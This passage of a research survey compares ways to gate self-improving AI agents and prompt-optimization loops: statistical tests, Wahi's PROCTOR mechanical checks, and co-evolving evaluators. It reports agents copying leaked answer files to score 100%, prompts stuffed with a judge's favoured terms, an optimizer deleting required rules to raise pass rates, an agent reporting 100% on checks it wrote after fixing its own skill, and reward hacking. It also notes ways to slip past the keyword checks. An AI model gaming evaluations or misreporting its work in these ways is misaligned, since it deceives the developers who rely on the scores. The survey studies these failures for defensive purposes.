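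The gate treated this as a decline and rolled the proposal back. If the two passes had come in reverse order, the gate would have recorded a 25-point gain and promoted an identical agent. PACE would not have promoted it, because a net gain of five cases gives a wealth of at most 7.6.

The office results include 15 such comparisons of an agent with itself. The gate accepted five and rolled back ten. Four of the five acceptances were ties, so the second pass scored lower ten times and higher once. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. Perhaps conditions on the hosted service tended to be worse during the second pass. A test designed to rule out luck does not protect against a steady bias. If the program always runs the incumbent first, the candidate may be at a disadvantage. Running them in random order would be an easy precaution.

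The same noise affects claims about how well evolution works. Li and colleagues scored each accepted agent on 40 further tasks. In one office run, the same version scored 20.0% in one round and 42.5% in the next. They therefore subtract the unchanged agent's gain from each method's gain, and attribute the remainder to evolution only if it exceeds the spread of the unchanged agent's four scores.

On bug-fixing tasks with DeepSeek v4 Pro, seven of nine runs met this standard. With GLM and another model, MiniMax, only three of the 15 comparable runs did. None of the nine DeepSeek runs on office tasks met it, nor did any comparable run on questions about a manufacturer's data. Even the seven successes should be read with some caution, because the unchanged agent's score fell by 2.5 to 10 points in those runs, and subtracting that fall from the method's change in score makes its gain look larger.

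Averaging repeated runs can remove part of this noise. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting*, evolved the stored knowledge of an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. Their gate averages five runs on 20 validation tasks and rolls back a round if the average falls more than five points below the previous round's. The gate accepted the first two rounds, which scored 81% and 88%. The third scored 80%, so the gate discarded everything the agent had added in that round.

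Scores on 40 separate test tasks followed the same pattern, rising from 78.0% to 80.0% and then falling to 75.5%. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the third round had overfitted. The evidence is fairly weak, because the final drop of 4.5 points has a standard error of about 3.3 points from variation between runs alone. Repeating the runs also doesn't show whether the 20 chosen tasks are typical. The five-point allowance adds another risk, because each round is compared only with the one before, so four accepted rounds could lose up to 20 points in total.

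### Guarding the tasks an agent already handles

PACE weighs wins against losses, regardless of which tasks the losses occur on. A candidate could fix many old failures while breaking some tasks that used to work. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a two-gate rule that measures these effects separately.

Let Z be the share of tasks on which the incumbent fails. Let L be the amount that improvement on those tasks adds to the overall score, which is the average improvement on them multiplied by Z. Finally, let δ be the largest average change that the developer will allow on the tasks the incumbent already handles, with rises and falls both counted as change. The handled tasks make up a share 1 − Z of the total. At worst, all the change on them is loss, so

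overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Suppose the incumbent fails on 30% of tasks, so Z = 0.3. The candidate raises the average score on those tasks by a third, which gives L = 0.10, and the developer sets δ at 0.05. The overall gain is then at least 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5 points.

That calculation uses the true values, but a developer has only estimates. The first gate requires the estimate of L to reach a set minimum, and the second requires the estimated change on handled tasks to stay within δ. The rule then subtracts a margin of error for each quantity and promotes the candidate only if the guaranteed gain is still positive. If each margin in the example were 0.02, the guarantee would shrink from 6.5 points to about 3.

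By the formula Cai and colleagues use, estimating the failure rate to within a margin of two points with 95% confidence requires about 4,600 cases. With 40 cases the margin is 21 points, which is more than L, so the candidate in the example could not pass. The formula makes almost no assumptions about the data. A less cautious one would require fewer cases, but a gate set of a few dozen would still be too small.

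Their experiment shows how strict such a gate can be. A model generated 288 outputs to try to improve an agent that solves data-science programming problems. With 48 validation tasks for each group of candidates, the gate passed only two outputs. Both met the target on a separate audit, but so did many of the rejected ones. The audit estimated that 26% to 39% of outputs met the target, depending on how the model had generated them. The gate also can't pass improvements to an agent that is already close to a perfect score, because the possible gain is too small to cover the allowance for losses.

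The protection for handled tasks is an average, so it can miss failures concentrated in the most important tasks. With δ at 0.05, a candidate may fail completely on one in twenty of the tasks that used to work. If those are the requests that a customer-service agent should refuse, the overall score could still rise by the guaranteed amount. Cai and colleagues work out stricter versions that limit the change within every sufficiently large group of tasks, but these versions need even more data.

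### Where the guarantees stop

PACE's 5% guarantee applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. If a loop tests 100 worthless candidates, it may promote five of them on average without violating the guarantee. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and argues that the limit is still a large improvement on the simple rule. In practice the loop should promote fewer than five, since small gate sets rarely produce enough disagreements for a worthless candidate to reach the threshold.

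Cai and colleagues do offer a guarantee for the whole run. They divide one error allowance among all the steps so that, at a chosen confidence level, every adopted gain is real and the gains add up. Dividing PACE's 5% error allowance equally among 100 candidates would raise its threshold from 20 to 2,000, and a candidate would need 19 straight wins instead of eight. ZayxShawn considers such corrections unnecessary and points to the corrected test that missed the planted improvement.

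The better choice seems to depend on how promoted prompts are used. In a loop that only collects material for further search, five useless prompts waste some computation. If every promotion changes the agent that customers use, a limit on errors across the whole run is easier to justify, even if it means missing some improvements.

Both methods also assume that the gate cases did not shape the candidate. If a proposer has seen those cases, it can write a prompt that does better on them but no better elsewhere. Such a candidate wins more than half of the disagreements on the gate set, so the bets are no longer fair and the 5% limit does not hold. Hiding the cases helps, but each promotion still reveals a little about them, because later candidates build on versions that did well there. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question and does not claim that the theorem covers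 it. Cai and colleagues require the gate data to be separate from the failures that the proposer learned from, and they collect new data after each adoption.

A more basic limitation is that a significance test can only rule out luck, so it can't detect an exploit that works repeatedly. If a candidate uses a phrase that makes a judge pass bad answers, it will still be promoted after eight such wins in a row. The prompt that raised a judge's pass rate by using the judge's vocabulary would almost certainly have passed any of the tests described here.

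Cai and colleagues show that if the score for an outcome never differs from the outcome's true value by more than ε, a guaranteed gain of γ in the score guarantees a real gain of only γ − 2ε. The 6.5-point guarantee in the example therefore disappears once ε reaches 3.25 points. A pass-or-fail grader that accepts a worthless answer is wrong by 100 points on that answer, so the formula gives no guarantee for an evaluator that an agent can fool.

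Supporters of statistical gates can fairly reply that this is a fault in the evaluator, not the test. ZayxShawn concedes a similar limit in the gate set, which cannot reveal improvements that its cases do not cover. But if the test depends on a sound score, it can settle a promotion only after something else has established that the score is sound.

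## The view that fixed checks should overrule the scoring model

A statistical gate is only as sound as the score it tests. People who favour fixed checks argue that when a language model does the grading, its mistakes follow patterns that a loop can learn to exploit. They therefore want to treat the model's verdict as advice that mechanical rules can overrule. Wahi's field report on several months of running prompt loops in production gives the fullest statement of this view. It covers ten test suites, nine in contract and compliance review and one in code quality.

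Many developers already rely mainly on mechanical checks. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) classifies fifty agent loops from a public library by their main way of verifying results. Half use deterministic checks and another fifth use rules, while 11 depend on a model judge and one on a person. Tasks like contract review are harder because no script can check whether an explanation is right.

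### Why more verdicts do not correct a judge

Wahi's code-quality judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it. A human expert gave the service 1 because it would crash under sustained load. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. The judge had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so an instruction to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

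Asking the same model again mostly repeats the mistake. If the errors of n verdicts have an average correlation of ρ, the verdicts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates ρ at 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by a single Qwen3 model. At 0.95, nine votes are worth 1.05.

Using different models as judges helps, but the panel is still worth far fewer independent votes than it has members. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better 3.5 votes for a panel of ten, and finds that differences in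 model family or prompt style do not remove the shared errors.

Giving a judge tools to check the facts does not solve the problem either. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave tool-using judges a false note attributed to an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges got right without it, even though they had collected decisive evidence. Sometimes a judge verified the result, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. An agent's output could contain a similar false claim.

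Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, tested judges as the only gate in a loop. They reason that a judge without an answer key must in effect solve the question itself and see whether the candidate's answer matches. If the judge solves a share c of the questions, and each has k possible answers, the chance that it rates a correct answer above a wrong one is at most

1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

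The formula's ceiling is no better than a coin toss when c = 1/k, the rate for guessing. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of research mathematics questions with five options. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.54, and the measured value was 0.49.

A mathematics loop finished at 23.8% on held-out questions when its gate was a judge, 35.0% when the gate accepted changes at random, and 36.3% when the gate had the answer key. On factual questions, a judge that had passed the researchers' screening accepted no harmful changes but had a false-rejection rate of 44%. That loop finished at 82.5%, compared with 87.5% for random acceptance. Each gate had only two or three runs, and the factual results overlap, but the judge's disadvantage in mathematics appeared in every run.

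A lenient judge can also stop a self-evolving agent from removing bad skills. *The Blind Curator* (2026) notes that such an agent discards these skills after it sees them fail, so a judge that misses the failures silently disables this process.

### Three failures in production

The prompt that lost its whole scoring guide is Wahi's clearest example of a good score from a broken system. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because error handling that nobody had thought of as part of the evaluator supplied a default rating, and only a human audit caught the problem.

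The prompt that raised the reasoning score from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no gain in precision, added to every explanation a stock preamble full of terms the judge favoured. This raised the score more easily than better analysis would have, and it broke no rule and needed no tools. Nothing in the loop's history had pointed the optimizer to the judge's sensitivity to those terms.

The third failure came from leaked answers, not a judge's preferences. In early runs, agents could read files, and their workspaces still held saved results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Some agents copied those answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the affected runs scored 100%. After Wahi deleted the saved results and removed the file tools, the same skill scored 68.1%, or 32 cases. The pattern was the same on five other suites, and clean scores across all six ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.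 Some of the gap may come from losing the file tools, since Wahi made both changes at once.

A badly written test case exposed the copying. The case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, but the affected runs passed.

### Six attempts to improve the judge

Wahi first spent six rounds trying to improve the judge that rated code quality. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

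| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

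In the first five rounds, the judge gave its score and then wrote reasons that justified it. In round 6, it wrote its reasons before giving a score, with the scoring guide unchanged. Wahi concludes that a model can ignore written guidance but cannot get around a constraint on the order of its output, and prefers such constraints.

The evidence for this is weak. The first five rounds differ by at most two folders, and the last round beats the original by three. A model also produced most of the labels. Small tuning sets were another problem. A prompt that matched 80% of the labels on 15 folders matched only 51.9% on the full suite.

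Labelled examples may work better than instructions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 human-graded samples to add examples to a judge's prompt. Agreement on ten other samples rose from 0.80 to 0.86, and the judge's bias in rating completeness shrank by a third.

### Five layers around the judge

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, keeps the judge but limits what its approval can do. The innermost layer isolates the agent under test in a clean workspace without file tools, so it has no saved answers to find. This isolation made four cases time out, because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file that it could no longer reach. An instruction to skip the file, placed at the end of the prompt section, fixed two of them. The other two passed only when Wahi gave the new instruction explicit priority and moved it above the old one.

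Another layer separates the roles, so no component can both propose a change and apply it. A coordinating agent runs the tests, edits the files and applies patches. Three other model calls have no tools and start fresh each round. One diagnoses failures, one drafts a patch, and one, called the Teacher, grades the patch's text.

*AEVAL* (2026) gives a production example of what can happen without this separation. An agent testing a newly changed skill found that a configuration entry was missing. It repaired the skill, reran it and reported a 100% pass on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. An agent that is good at debugging will hide any fault it can fix, so the developer never learns that the submitted version was broken.

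PROCTOR's mechanical checks run before the Teacher sees a patch. They reject it if it

- adds more than one example;
- edits more than two instructions, or five when the diagnosing model has called for a restructuring;
- tells the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services;
- leaves a prompt that no longer parses or that changes the required output format.

The last check would probably have stopped the prompt without a scoring guide. It also addresses the opposite failure, in which correct answers could score zero because a rewritten prompt asked for a list and the scoring code expected a different structure.

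Let S be the current prompt and p the patch. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the search cases. The acceptance rule has two parts:

apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

keep p only if R(S + p) ≥ R(S)

The Teacher can therefore block a patch, but its approval cannot override a failed mechanical check. Wahi keeps the Teacher because some questions require judgement. For example, a limit on contract length is a good rule if it comes from company policy, but memorization if it was inferred from three failed test cases, even when the wording is identical. The order of the gates also saves computation, since the mechanical checks use almost none and running the suite uses nearly all of the loop's total.

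The second part of the rule is the bare comparison that ZayxShawn criticizes, and it accepts ties. PROCTOR has a frozen held-out split, but the score on that split does not decide promotion. The coordinator receives only the overall held-out pass rate and records a warning if the search score rises while the held-out score does not. Seven of the ten suites have no held-out split because they have fewer than 20 cases.

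The largest suite has 81 search cases and 19 held-out ones. In one run the search score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim of generalization. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, which is far too little evidence for PACE to have promoted the new prompt.

The final layer makes deliberate use of the accident with the full stop. Wahi plants unpassable cases, whose expected answers no honest agent would give, so a perfect score stops any promotion and starts an audit. These cases can reveal a leak even if nobody anticipated the agent's route. They work best against cheating that affects every case. If an exploit affects a random 30% of cases, one unpassable case has a 30% chance of revealing it, and three have a 66% chance.

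In a follow-up paper, Wahi adds that passing such a case is a warning sign but does not prove cheating, because a coincidence or a scoring fault could also cause a pass. Developers should also leave these cases out of the ordinary quality score.

### What the gates rejected

Wahi's logs list 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds.

| Reason | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pass rate after the patch | 6 | A fall from 88.9% to 33.3% on one suite |
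| Instruction to use outside tools | 3 | A patch told the agent to read files or run commands |
| Too many new examples | 2 | A patch exceeded the limit of one |
| Placeholder in place of instructions | 1 | The prompt without a scoring guide |
| Unpassable case passed | 1 | An agent used saved answers |

Wahi is too generous in describing each of these as a bad promotion that the gates prevented. The gate in use at the time promoted the prompt without a scoring guide, and a person caught it later. Both patches with too many examples arose because PROCTOR's instructions to the optimizer allowed three examples while its check allowed one. That leaves three clear catches by the mechanical checks, one alarm caused by a test case that was impossible to pass, and six reversals after a new test run. No gate rejected anything on the 100-case run. Wahi compares the layers to insurance against rare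 but damaging events.

All six reversed patches had passed the mechanical checks, and the Teacher had approved them. The Teacher reads a patch but never sees the agent use it. A sensible new rule can conflict with another rule in the prompt, or apply to cases its author did not consider. The largest drop was probably from eight passes to three on a suite of nine cases.

An independent experiment found the same weakness. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, asked a judge to predict the effects of 45 edits to an agent's written skills. Its predictions correlated with the actual changes in test scores at 0.39 on spreadsheet tasks and at about zero on biomedical programming tasks. In one run, the judge expected two edits to do harm. One added general file checks and raised the test score by ten points. The other changed "create summary files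 when required" to a rule for every task, and the score fell by five points.

The same judge did much better with finished skills. Its ranking agreed with the test results in 108 of 126 pairs, and ten of the 18 mismatches were ties on the test. A judge that reads text may help developers shortlist complete versions without running them, but Piao and colleagues advise developers to keep an edit only after running it.

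*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) compares letting a model choose which entries to keep in an agent's playbook with selecting them through randomized trials. Average task success across four settings was 33.9% with the model's choices and 48.3% with the trials. The model still did worse than the trials in all three settings where its input also included whether each task had succeeded.

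### HarnessEvolve's two gates

*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also runs checks before a performance test, but gives a model a larger part in those checks. Separate agents run the tasks, evaluate the results, propose edits and screen them. To diagnose a failure, the proposing agent compares the failed run with one in which the agent had the correct answer but still had to work through the steps. The comparison helps it find the first wrong action, but also gives it easy access to the answers when it writes an edit.

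The gate agent therefore looks for leaked answers. A model compares each edited file with the failed questions and their answers and gives it a leakage score from 0 to 1. The gate rejects any edit that scores above 0.8. The gate also counts new examples and rejects any edit that adds more than five to a file. It returns rejected edits to the proposing agent with a reason, for up to three revisions.

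An edit that passes both checks must then pass the performance gate. With the paper's settings, it must score at least as well as the incumbent on the current batch of 40 tasks and lose no more than 2.5 points (one task) on either of the two previous batches. At the end of each pass through the training data, results on a held-out set determine which of the accepted versions to keep.

Unlike Wahi's field report, the experiments compare the system with and without the leakage and example checks. On questions about telecom networks, the full system reached 86.9% accuracy, and the version without these checks reached 80.1%. Both versions kept the performance gate, so the checks seem to have removed edits that raised scores on the training batches without helping on new questions. This is one result on one dataset, and it does not separate the effect of the model's leakage check from that of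 the simple count. Removing the comparison with successful runs lowered accuracy much more, to 57.8%.

Jiang and colleagues and Wahi differ in emphasis but give models much the same authority. In both systems, a model can block an edit, but the edit stays only if the measured score holds up.

### How well the view stands up

Mechanical rules catch only what their designers foresaw. PROCTOR's scan for tool use matches a list of known phrasings, so a patch that gives the same instruction in other words will pass. The limits on edits are also weaker than they look, because one edit can replace a large block of text and many small edits can add up. Wahi acknowledges these gaps and relies on the unpassable cases to cover some of them, because those cases detect the result of cheating, whatever the method. An agent that cheated selectively and failed the unpassable case would still escape detection.

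Retries also give a bad patch more chances to be approved. When the Teacher rejects a patch, the optimizer can revise it, for up to three attempts in total, and it keeps a record of the earlier objections. A patch that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better suited to this Teacher. Even if the optimizer learned nothing from the objections, a bad patch would have a 49% chance of approval within three attempts if the Teacher wrongly approved one bad draft in five and its mistakes on successive drafts were independent. Wahi addresses this by capping the number of attempts, which the field report calls "a mitigation, not a solution". HarnessEvolve has the same weakness, because it also returns reasons with each rejection.

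The evidence for the whole design comes from one team that used one model family, mostly on suites of fewer than 20 cases, with one run per result. Wahi replies that repeating a run on an unchanged suite usually moved the score by no more than one case, and that other researchers have found similar biases in other model families. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) supports the second point, finding that the errors of judges without reference answers carry over between families. But Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimizer to a companion paper, so the field report cannot show how much better a loop does with the five layers than without them.

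*A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (2026) reports a direct comparison that is more favorable to model judges. Its agent writes small operators for answering questions exactly, and a fixed gate tests each one against trusted operations. When a model judge replaced the gate, it admitted none of 138 faulty operators and wrongly rejected two of 14 correct ones, while the gate wrongly rejected one. The gate's clearer advantage was that an auditor could rerun the check and get the same answer. The judge also had an easier task than it would have in a loop, because no proposer was adapting to its decisions.

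A more serious difficulty for Wahi's position is that PROCTOR's final score often comes from a model acting as judge. In the two contract suites, which have 147 cases between them, a model decides whether each free-form output satisfies a written requirement, and the pass rate R in the acceptance rule is calculated from those verdicts. The stock preamble that raised the reasoning score could have passed all four mechanical checks, and R would have risen. The held-out score would probably have risen too, since the same judge marks both sets. In the follow-up paper, Wahi accepts that new cases can fail to reveal a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere. Wahi replies that only a model can grade meaning at this scale, so the aim is to limit the damage from its mistakes.

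Fixed checks also depend on correct labels. In one of Wahi's compliance suites, a fault in the import code marked some defective contracts as acceptable, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the evaluator counted this as an error. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, and the pass rate went up. No rule about examples, tools or output format would have caught the deletion.

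## The view that the evaluator should be improved along with the agent

A developer who finds a labelling fault like that one has to repair the evaluator. Supporters of the third view want the loop to make such repairs routinely. They argue that an evaluator suited to a weak agent becomes less useful as the agent improves.

One reason to improve the evaluator is that a fixed one eventually stops distinguishing between strong candidates. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved an agent that writes research papers. In a control run, they kept the reviewer model fixed. By the end, it accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its decisions could not be used to choose between writers. Human reviewers had accepted only half of the real papers in the matching dataset.

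The agent may also learn to exploit the evaluator's flaws. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in training that changes a model's weights. With a fixed scoring guide, the rate of known reward-hacking patterns in the model's writing rose from 7.7% before training to 13.8% after it. When a designer agent could revise the scoring system every five training steps, the rate fell to 6.5%.

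A new run then used the final scoring system from the start. On role-play, the resulting model scored 60.6, compared with 65.7 when the scoring system evolved during training and 60.9 before any training. Perhaps each version worked because it addressed the mistakes the model was making at the time.

### Prompts for the solver and the grader

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) revises the prompts of both an agent that solves tasks and an agent that grades the results. An updating agent rewrites the grader's prompt in odd rounds and the solver's in even rounds, which makes it easier to see what each change did. *DUET* updates the prompts without an answer key but uses a labelled validation set to choose which versions to keep.

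On a set of financial questions, the solver's score rose from 92.8% to 96.5%, compared with 94.4% for GEPA with a fixed grader. The grader's choice between two outputs also matched the benchmark's preference more often, up from 67.9% to 75.0%. When Gao and colleagues updated the grader but kept the solver fixed, agreement reached only 68.8%, so the grader seems to learn from the new mistakes of a changing solver.

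The comparison with GEPA probably overstates the value of a changing evaluator, because DUET also differs from GEPA in how it selects tasks and limits edits. Gao and colleagues ran DUET's solver updates with each benchmark's own fixed reference evaluator. The solver did about as well as with the evolving evaluator on financial questions (96.0%) and spreadsheets (84.7% with both), better on office documents (54.9% against 52.2%) and worse on customer service (86.1% against 89.4%). An evolving evaluator therefore seems most useful to a developer who doesn't already have a good one.

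*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect more cleanly. Its system revises an agent and its evaluator during a single task, without an answer key. The system passed 37.0% of 600 office-workflow tasks, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator's instructions stayed fixed. The difference is small given that scores varied by nearly two points between runs, but two other benchmarks showed similar gains. The initial and final evaluators also chose from the same six outputs per task. The final evaluator's choices passed 4.6 points more often, which is direct evidence that its judgment had improved.

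A search guided by the benchmark's real scores reached 42.6%. This is an upper bound because the search used the same scores as the final grading, but it shows how much an evaluator without access to the answers still misses.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator

The system of Iacob and colleagues takes its name from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in the same place. It keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains one or more agents that do the task, one or more evaluators, and a meta-agent that can edit all of this code, including its own. The meta-agent cannot edit the program that runs the search and records the scores. The search proceeds in epochs:

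1. **Freeze.** One evaluator scores every candidate and does not change until the epoch ends.
2. **Search.** The program creates new workspaces and tests existing ones, favouring parents whose descendants have done well. Since each workspace includes an evaluator, the search also produces challengers to the frozen one.
3. **Compare.** At the end of the epoch, the program compares the frozen evaluator and its challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For papers, the answers are past decisions to accept or reject; for proofs, they are human grades. The meta-agent does not see these cases.
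4. **Replace.** A challenger takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher than the same estimate for the frozen evaluator.
5. **Erase.** After a replacement, the program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the papers or proofs themselves, along with independent results such as software tests.

The cautious estimate is a lower confidence bound. If an evaluator has judged S anchor cases correctly and F incorrectly, the bound is the 5th percentile of

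Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

which is a probability distribution for its true accuracy. A frozen evaluator with 40 correct out of 50 gets about 0.69. A challenger with five out of five gets only 0.61, so it does not take over.

The promotion rule compares two bounds without testing the difference between them. A challenger with 41 correct out of 50 would therefore replace an evaluator with 40, although a difference of one case could easily be luck. This is a weaker standard than the one Iacob and colleagues describe in a blog post about the system, where they say they promote a challenger only when they are fairly sure that it is better.

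Erasing scores adds computation because the new evaluator must score old work again when the search returns to it. The program therefore places each checkpoint after about twice as many evaluations as the one before. With the budget of 12,288 evaluations used in most of the main runs, this limits re-scoring to fewer than 24,576 records in total, while a checkpoint every 100 evaluations could require re-scoring about 750,000.

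### Results in coding, papers and proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search whose evaluators never changed.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding exercises passed | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks |
| Long software tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks |
| Papers accepted by model reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% | 100 papers, four reviewers |
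| Average proof grade, shorter search | 3.73 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 | 20 problems, three graders |
| Average proof grade, longest search | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | 20 problems, three graders |

For coding, software tests already supplied a sound score, and the evolving evaluator was an additional code reviewer. The agent solved three more exercises and two more long tasks. On the exercises, the larger benefit was that the search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. A review takes one model call by default, while a coding test requires the agent to attempt the whole task. Nine in ten accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, so one edit could improve both.

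The paper-writing result is the largest, and the two searches used similar numbers of tokens (44.6 million and 42.5 million). One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system, but excluding that reviewer still leaves a gap of 42.0% to 25.7%. However, no human judged the papers, and language models tend to share errors, so some of the gain may come from writing that appeals to model reviewers.

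The proof results are mixed. The first prover used more tokens than the fixed-evaluator search and only matched its result. The best prover from a longer search averaged a higher grade than a hand-built system (4.33 against 4.07) but earned full marks less often (48.3% against 55.0%). Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, it averaged 4.03, against 4.08 for the hand-built system. With standard errors of about 0.4, none of these differences in average grade is convincing.

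A further experiment changed the test cases and kept the judging method mostly the same. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the loop gradually added obstacles. The same agents were finally tested on writing rewards to teach the robot to jump. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five without them. For some tasks, adding harder cases may be a simpler way to renew an evaluator than evolving a new judge.

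### Training a reviewer on its predecessor's mistakes

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues addressed this by collecting the machine-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted. In the next epoch, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting those papers. The selection score became

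Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ the share of bad anchor papers that it rejects, and r the share of the collected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither shortcut pays.

The selected reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers in a held-out test and 29% to 31% of the evolved writers' papers. It was 80% accurate on the human-written papers, down from 84% for an earlier reviewer in the same run. These rates imply that it rejected about 19 of the 50 papers that human reviewers had accepted, and that the earlier reviewer rejected about 12.

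The method treats every collected paper as a mistake, although no human checked whether any deserved acceptance. Equal acceptance rates indicate fairness only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody measured.

### Several evaluators at once

A simpler remedy is to average the scores of several judges, since a candidate that exploits one judge may not fool the others. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out how far this helps by dividing each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging reduces the specific part but not the shared part.

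Disagreement among the judges reveals only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect the shared errors from the judges' scores alone. If five judges each add a point for a confident tone, their scores look exactly as they would if confident answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence of quality can distinguish the two cases.

Judges can share a large part of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, but this would have happened on less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

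Search amplifies whatever error remains after averaging. If the loop picks the best of K candidates, and the panel's average error has variance v and roughly follows a bell curve, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

√(2v ln K)

apart from any constant bias. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit is 10.7 points for ten candidates and 18.6 for a thousand. Nine judges with independent errors would cut it by two thirds. Nine judges worth only 2.18 independent votes would cut it by about one third.

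In an experiment on 120 arithmetic problems, a panel of five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. None of the more elaborate weightings clearly beat the plain average. Afrin and Shihab's proof assumes that the errors stay equally well behaved once the proposer has seen earlier scores, and they do not extend it to fully co-evolving training. An ensemble is an easy improvement, but it still needs an anchor to expose errors the judges share.

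### Whether a changing evaluator can be trusted

Scores from different evaluators are not comparable. If an agent scores 80% in one epoch and 70% in the next, it may have become worse or the evaluator may have become stricter. Iacob and colleagues therefore freeze the evaluator within each epoch and erase its scores afterwards. When they kept the old scores in a control run, the ranking of candidates barely changed after the evaluator was replaced (a correlation of at least 0.90), so the new evaluator had little influence.

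This makes scores consistent within an epoch, but it cannot identify the best writer of the whole run. Iacob and colleagues have to choose a winner from each epoch and compare the winners using outside reviewers. A developer who wants to deploy a winner would have to rescore both it and the incumbent with the same evaluator.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor limits evaluators to the distinctions it already contains, and that a biased anchor can mislead them. Wrong labels like those in Wahi's compliance suite would favour evaluators that repeat the error. Iacob and colleagues propose keeping the anchor as a safeguard and adding other objectives, such as rejecting the papers that fooled earlier reviewers.

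There is some evidence that the added objective matters more than replacing the evaluator. In a separate proof-writing experiment, the average grade was 3.05 with a fixed evaluator, 3.14 with replacement alone and 3.60 with both replacement and the added objective, though the confidence intervals overlap widely.

Promoting an evaluator can go wrong in the same ways as promoting an agent, but the effects are wider because a bad evaluator influences every later choice. If the program scores every evaluator on the whole anchor validation set, each replacement must raise the score on that set. In practice the program estimates these scores. If each estimate can be off by up to η, the new evaluator may score as much as 2η lower than the old one, or ten points lower when η is five.

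Even a real improvement on the anchor may not be enough. In the long software tasks, the reviewer's anchor score rose at each of the three replacements before the best coder appeared. Yet every reviewer except the last accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed their tests. These reviewers caught too few bad patches to have plausibly led the search to the best coder that way, so the coder's improvement probably came from shared code or chance. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones.

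The gate selected the best reviewer available without requiring it to meet a minimum standard. A developer could add one, such as having to reject most of a fresh sample of patches known to fail.

Other systems test a new evaluator on the agent's latest work. In *EvoRS*, Li and colleagues run the current and proposed scoring systems on the same recent outputs. A proposal must correct the fault that prompted it without disturbing the scores of sound outputs. The role-play score fell by 1.8 points when Li and colleagues removed the option to reject every proposal.

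Lin and colleagues have a fixed model compare the old and new evaluators' reports on the same outputs, once in each order, and the new evaluator must win both times. They warn that the agent, the evaluator and the fixed model may all misread the evidence in the same way. In one finance task, their evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose an output that failed.

These two gates use current outputs without any outside labels. The Red Queen Gödel Machine has outside labels, but only for a fixed set of cases. A gate that used both current outputs and outside labels would need a steady supply of trustworthy labels for the agent's latest work.

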